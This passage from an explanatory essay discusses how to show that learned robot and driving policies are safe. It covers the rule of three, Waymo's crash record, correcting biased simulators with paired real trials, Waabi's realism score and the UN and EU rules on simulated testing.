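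The most serious failures are the rarest, so real-world evidence about them is scarce. *Simulator realism* (2025), by Urtasun, founder of the self-driving truck company Waabi, puts human driving at roughly one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles and one death per 100 million. A truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so at that rate a fleet of 1,000 would take at least a year, on average, to have one fatal accident. Staging such accidents would be unethical and often impossible.

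### The rule of three

If a policy fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A run of *n* trials with no failures therefore rules out any failure rate above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table applies it to a robot arm that makes one lift every 30 seconds, day and night.

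| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 104 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 28 years |

To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, a tester needs 300,000 trials if there are no failures and about 474,000 if there is one. A policy with exactly that failure rate has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. Even a policy ten times safer fails this test about one time in four.

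The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent of each other, and that the policy stays the same throughout. Lifting one cup from one spot 300,000 times would reveal little about other cups. Simulated trials don't count towards the total either. The cup company's 1,000 simulated lifts give an upper limit on the arm's failure rate in the simulator, but not on a real tray.

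### What 271 million miles can show

Few developers of learned policies have as much real-world evidence as Waymo, which compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
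| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The result for injuries is strong. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky and its true average over that distance was nine, its rate would still be about 85% below the human one. An independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles also found fewer crashes, at 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

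There is less evidence for single cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, its true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also had none in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, which lowers the limit to 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.7 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the upper limit on their death rate under the rule of three would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. Showing a rate one-tenth of the human one would take three billion miles without a death. At the three million miles a week assumed earlier, that would take about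 19 years, though a growing fleet would cover the distance sooner.

We can reasonably infer that a car that has 95% fewer serious crashes and doesn't speed or drive drunk will cause fewer deaths, though this inference could fail if the car had a rare fault that usually killed people. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its Driver avoided every crash when it replaced the human who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other human. These results come from simulation, so they can't serve as an independent check on a simulator.

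The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles. The closed-lane incidents of 2026 happened on freeways, and the earlier ones caused no injuries, so a serious weakness of this kind could fail to show up in the injury figures.

### What a new release inherits

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. A new release starts with no driverless miles of its own.

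The time needed to judge the new release on the road depends on which kind of harm is counted. In a week of three million miles, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have two at their past rate. A release that had become as dangerous as the average human driver would probably stand out within a week or two. To show that the new release was better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without one, or five weeks of driving. For deaths, it would need 300 million miles without one, which would take almost two years. Waymo updates its software more often than that, with at least two updates for closed lanes alone between June and November 2026.

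Miles driven on older software are still some evidence about a new release, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. Waymo also argues that the record supports its process for approving releases, and therefore supports future releases that pass the same process. This argument is fair as long as the process stays the same. But the process includes the Simulator and the Critic, and when Waymo updates the foundation model beneath them, a good record under the old versions is weaker evidence for the new ones.

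### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A developer who can afford only a few hundred real trials can still make use of a biased simulator. The method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses two sets of simulated trials. Each trial in the smaller set has a real counterpart that starts from the same situation, and the larger set is simulated only. Then

estimate = average of the large simulated set + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

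If the simulator overestimates performance by ten points on average, the first term is ten points too high and the second averages minus ten. The bias cancels out whatever its size, and the developer doesn't need to know its cause. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the method to robot policies.

Suppose a company runs a policy in 300 real trials and simulates the same 300 cases. The invented results are:

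| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 201 | 33 |
| Simulated failure | 3 | 63 |

The policy succeeds in 78% of the simulated trials and 68% of the real ones, so the correction is minus 10 points. In another 10,000 simulated trials, it succeeds 80% of the time. Its estimated real success rate is therefore 80% minus 10 points, or 70%.

The real trials alone would have given 68%. The difference arises because the 300 cases were slightly harder than usual, as shown by their simulated success rate of 78%, compared with 80% on the larger set. Adjusting for this reduces the margin of error from 5.3 points either way to about 3.8. Without the simulator, the company would have needed about 570 real trials to be as precise.

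The cases for real trials have to be a random sample. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) draws a set of test cases and then picks some of them at random for real trials. If the cup company kept its most fragile cups out of the real trials, the correction would not cover the simulator's errors on those cups. The need for a random sample is a serious restriction for driving, where nobody can stage a random sample of dangerous situations.

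### The correlation that saves trials

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which individual trials will fail. In the example above, the correlation between simulated and real results is about 0.7. If the two were unrelated, using the simulated results would make the estimate noisier than one from the real trials alone.

A standard statistical technique, *control variates*, avoids this by giving the simulated results less weight when they predict the real ones poorly. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated trials, the number of real trials needed falls to 1 − *r*² times the original number, where *r* is the trial-by-trial correlation between simulated and real results. The table shows how far a simulator could reduce the earlier figure of about 320 real trials to measure a success rate near 70%.

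| Trial-by-trial correlation | Real trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 240 |
| 0.7 | 163 |
| 0.9 | 61 |

The correlations from the robot studies, such as PrimeSim's 0.99, don't belong in this formula because they compare the average scores of different policies, or of policies on different tasks. A simulator could get every policy's average exactly right and still be useless for predicting single trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of real trials, and the simulator also shows 70% but picks the failures at random. The trial-by-trial correlation is then zero, and the simulator saves no real trials.

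Urtasun makes a similar objection to developers who compare only overall statistics, such as how often a vehicle brakes hard. The totals could match even if the simulated vehicle brakes for pedestrians who aren't there and the real one brakes for scraps of tyre on a highway.

### Why old pairs expire

The correction holds only for the policy that ran the paired trials, because a simulator's bias depends on what the policy does. Before training, the cup company's simulator was wrong on one lift in 200, so paired trials would have given a correction of about half a percentage point. After training, the arm succeeds almost every time in the simulator. Subtracting that correction would give an estimated success rate of about 99%, but the real rate is about 55%.

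Fresh pairs with the trained arm would give the right answer, but the company would need about as many real lifts as it would without a simulator. Training has moved the policy into the simulator's blind spot, so the simulator shows a success on nearly every lift, and its results contain almost no information about which lifts will fail.

A few real trials can correct an average, but they can't show that a disaster is rarer than one in 100,000. Suppose a policy completes a million simulated trials without failing, and 300 paired trials also show no failures. The correction and the estimated failure rate are then both zero. But the company has compared the simulator with reality only 300 times, so by the rule of three, the policy could still fail in up to 1% of real trials in ways that the simulator misses. Another million simulated trials would not lower that limit.

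### Waabi's paired drives

Waabi has published a realism score for its simulator, Waabi World, from paired tests. Its engineers take a real drive and build a digital copy of the scene, including the other vehicles and their movements, the weather, the light and the road surface. The copy supplies the opening moments, and then the same release of the driving software takes over in the simulator, where other road users react to it. The run typically lasts tens of seconds. The engineers then compare the path the vehicle took in simulation with the path it took on the road:

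realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun reports a score of 99.7%. This is much better evidence than realistic-looking video, because the score depends on whether the software behaves the same way on the road and in simulation. If the real vehicle braked hard for an object that wasn't there and the simulated one didn't, their paths would diverge and the score would fall. Both runs use the same software release, so the test measures the simulator and not a change in the driving software.

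But a high average is possible even with a few large errors. A score of 99.7% could mean that every simulated path was off by 0.3%, or that 997 out of 1,000 were perfect and three were completely wrong. Urtasun gives neither the number of tests nor the spread of the results. The published formula also doesn't define what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a 0.3% error for a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds would be 1.8 metres, about half the width of a freeway lane.

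The five examples in the post are routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for an exit ramp or making room for merging traffic, and none involves a crash or near miss. Their scores range from 99.0% to 99.8%. Urtasun calls the overall score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving. It is good evidence for situations like those Waabi tested, but it doesn't show that the simulator gets rare emergencies right, which are the main reason to simulate. Training could also push a later release towards the simulator's errors and lower its score, so Waabi would need new pairs for each release.

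Waabi could learn more from the same tests by counting safety events, such as hard braking or passing too close to another vehicle, in each real drive and its simulated copy. Prediction-powered inference requires these paired counts. Urtasun calls on all developers to publish realism scores. If they also published the paired event counts, outsiders could estimate how much a simulated safety record overstates the real one.

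### What regulators ask of simulated tests

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain supported the rules, which the forum added to two agreements and expects to take effect in January 2027. Under the first agreement, which the United States, Canada and China have not joined, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The second has no such mutual recognition, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice about the draft, explains that each member country then decides how much of the rules to put into its own law. So the vote alone places no new duties on Waymo in the United States.

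The rules allow simulated tests as evidence, but manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). London, who works for the driving simulator company rFpro, describes the draft version in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Under the draft, manufacturers had to state what each simulator is suitable for, along with its limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum level of accuracy, but it called for better simulation where the risk is higher.

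Simulated results then become part of a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Under the adopted UN Regulation 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors judge the safety case by deciding whether the "combined coverage" of virtual, track and road tests is enough to support the manufacturer's claims. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, takes this to mean that high mileage is not enough without evidence that the tests covered the right situations. Requiring that evidence would help with hazards such as closed lanes, which millions of ordinary miles may barely test.

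Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims, but these may be virtual too. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 allowing virtual tests, on the expectation that they stay within what the simulator can handle. If the assessor used the manufacturer's simulator, the tests would share that simulator's blind spots.

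The EU's 2022 approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, put a firmer limit on simulation. Approval tests "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the authority must carry out or witness a list of tests itself. These include roadworks marked by signs and cones, and signals from an officer directing traffic, where relevant to the vehicle's intended use. The authority also chooses the combinations of speeds, targets and road shapes, so the manufacturer can't prepare for a known set. These tests could expose a car that regularly drives into closed lanes, but not one that does so rarely, because even 30 clean runs past a set of cones wouldn't rule out a failure rate of up to 10%.

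Neither London's account of the draft nor the paragraphs Foretellix quotes include a requirement that the testing simulator differ from the training simulator. The duty to explain differences between simulated and real results comes closest to catching a shared blind spot, but how well it works will depend on which policy was used in the comparison. A manufacturer that validated its simulator with last year's software could truthfully report small differences even if this year's software had learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

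The UN rules also require manufacturers to keep monitoring performance once the vehicles are in use. For deaths and other very rare harms, most of the real evidence can come only from this monitoring, so the public bears some of the risk while that evidence accumulates.
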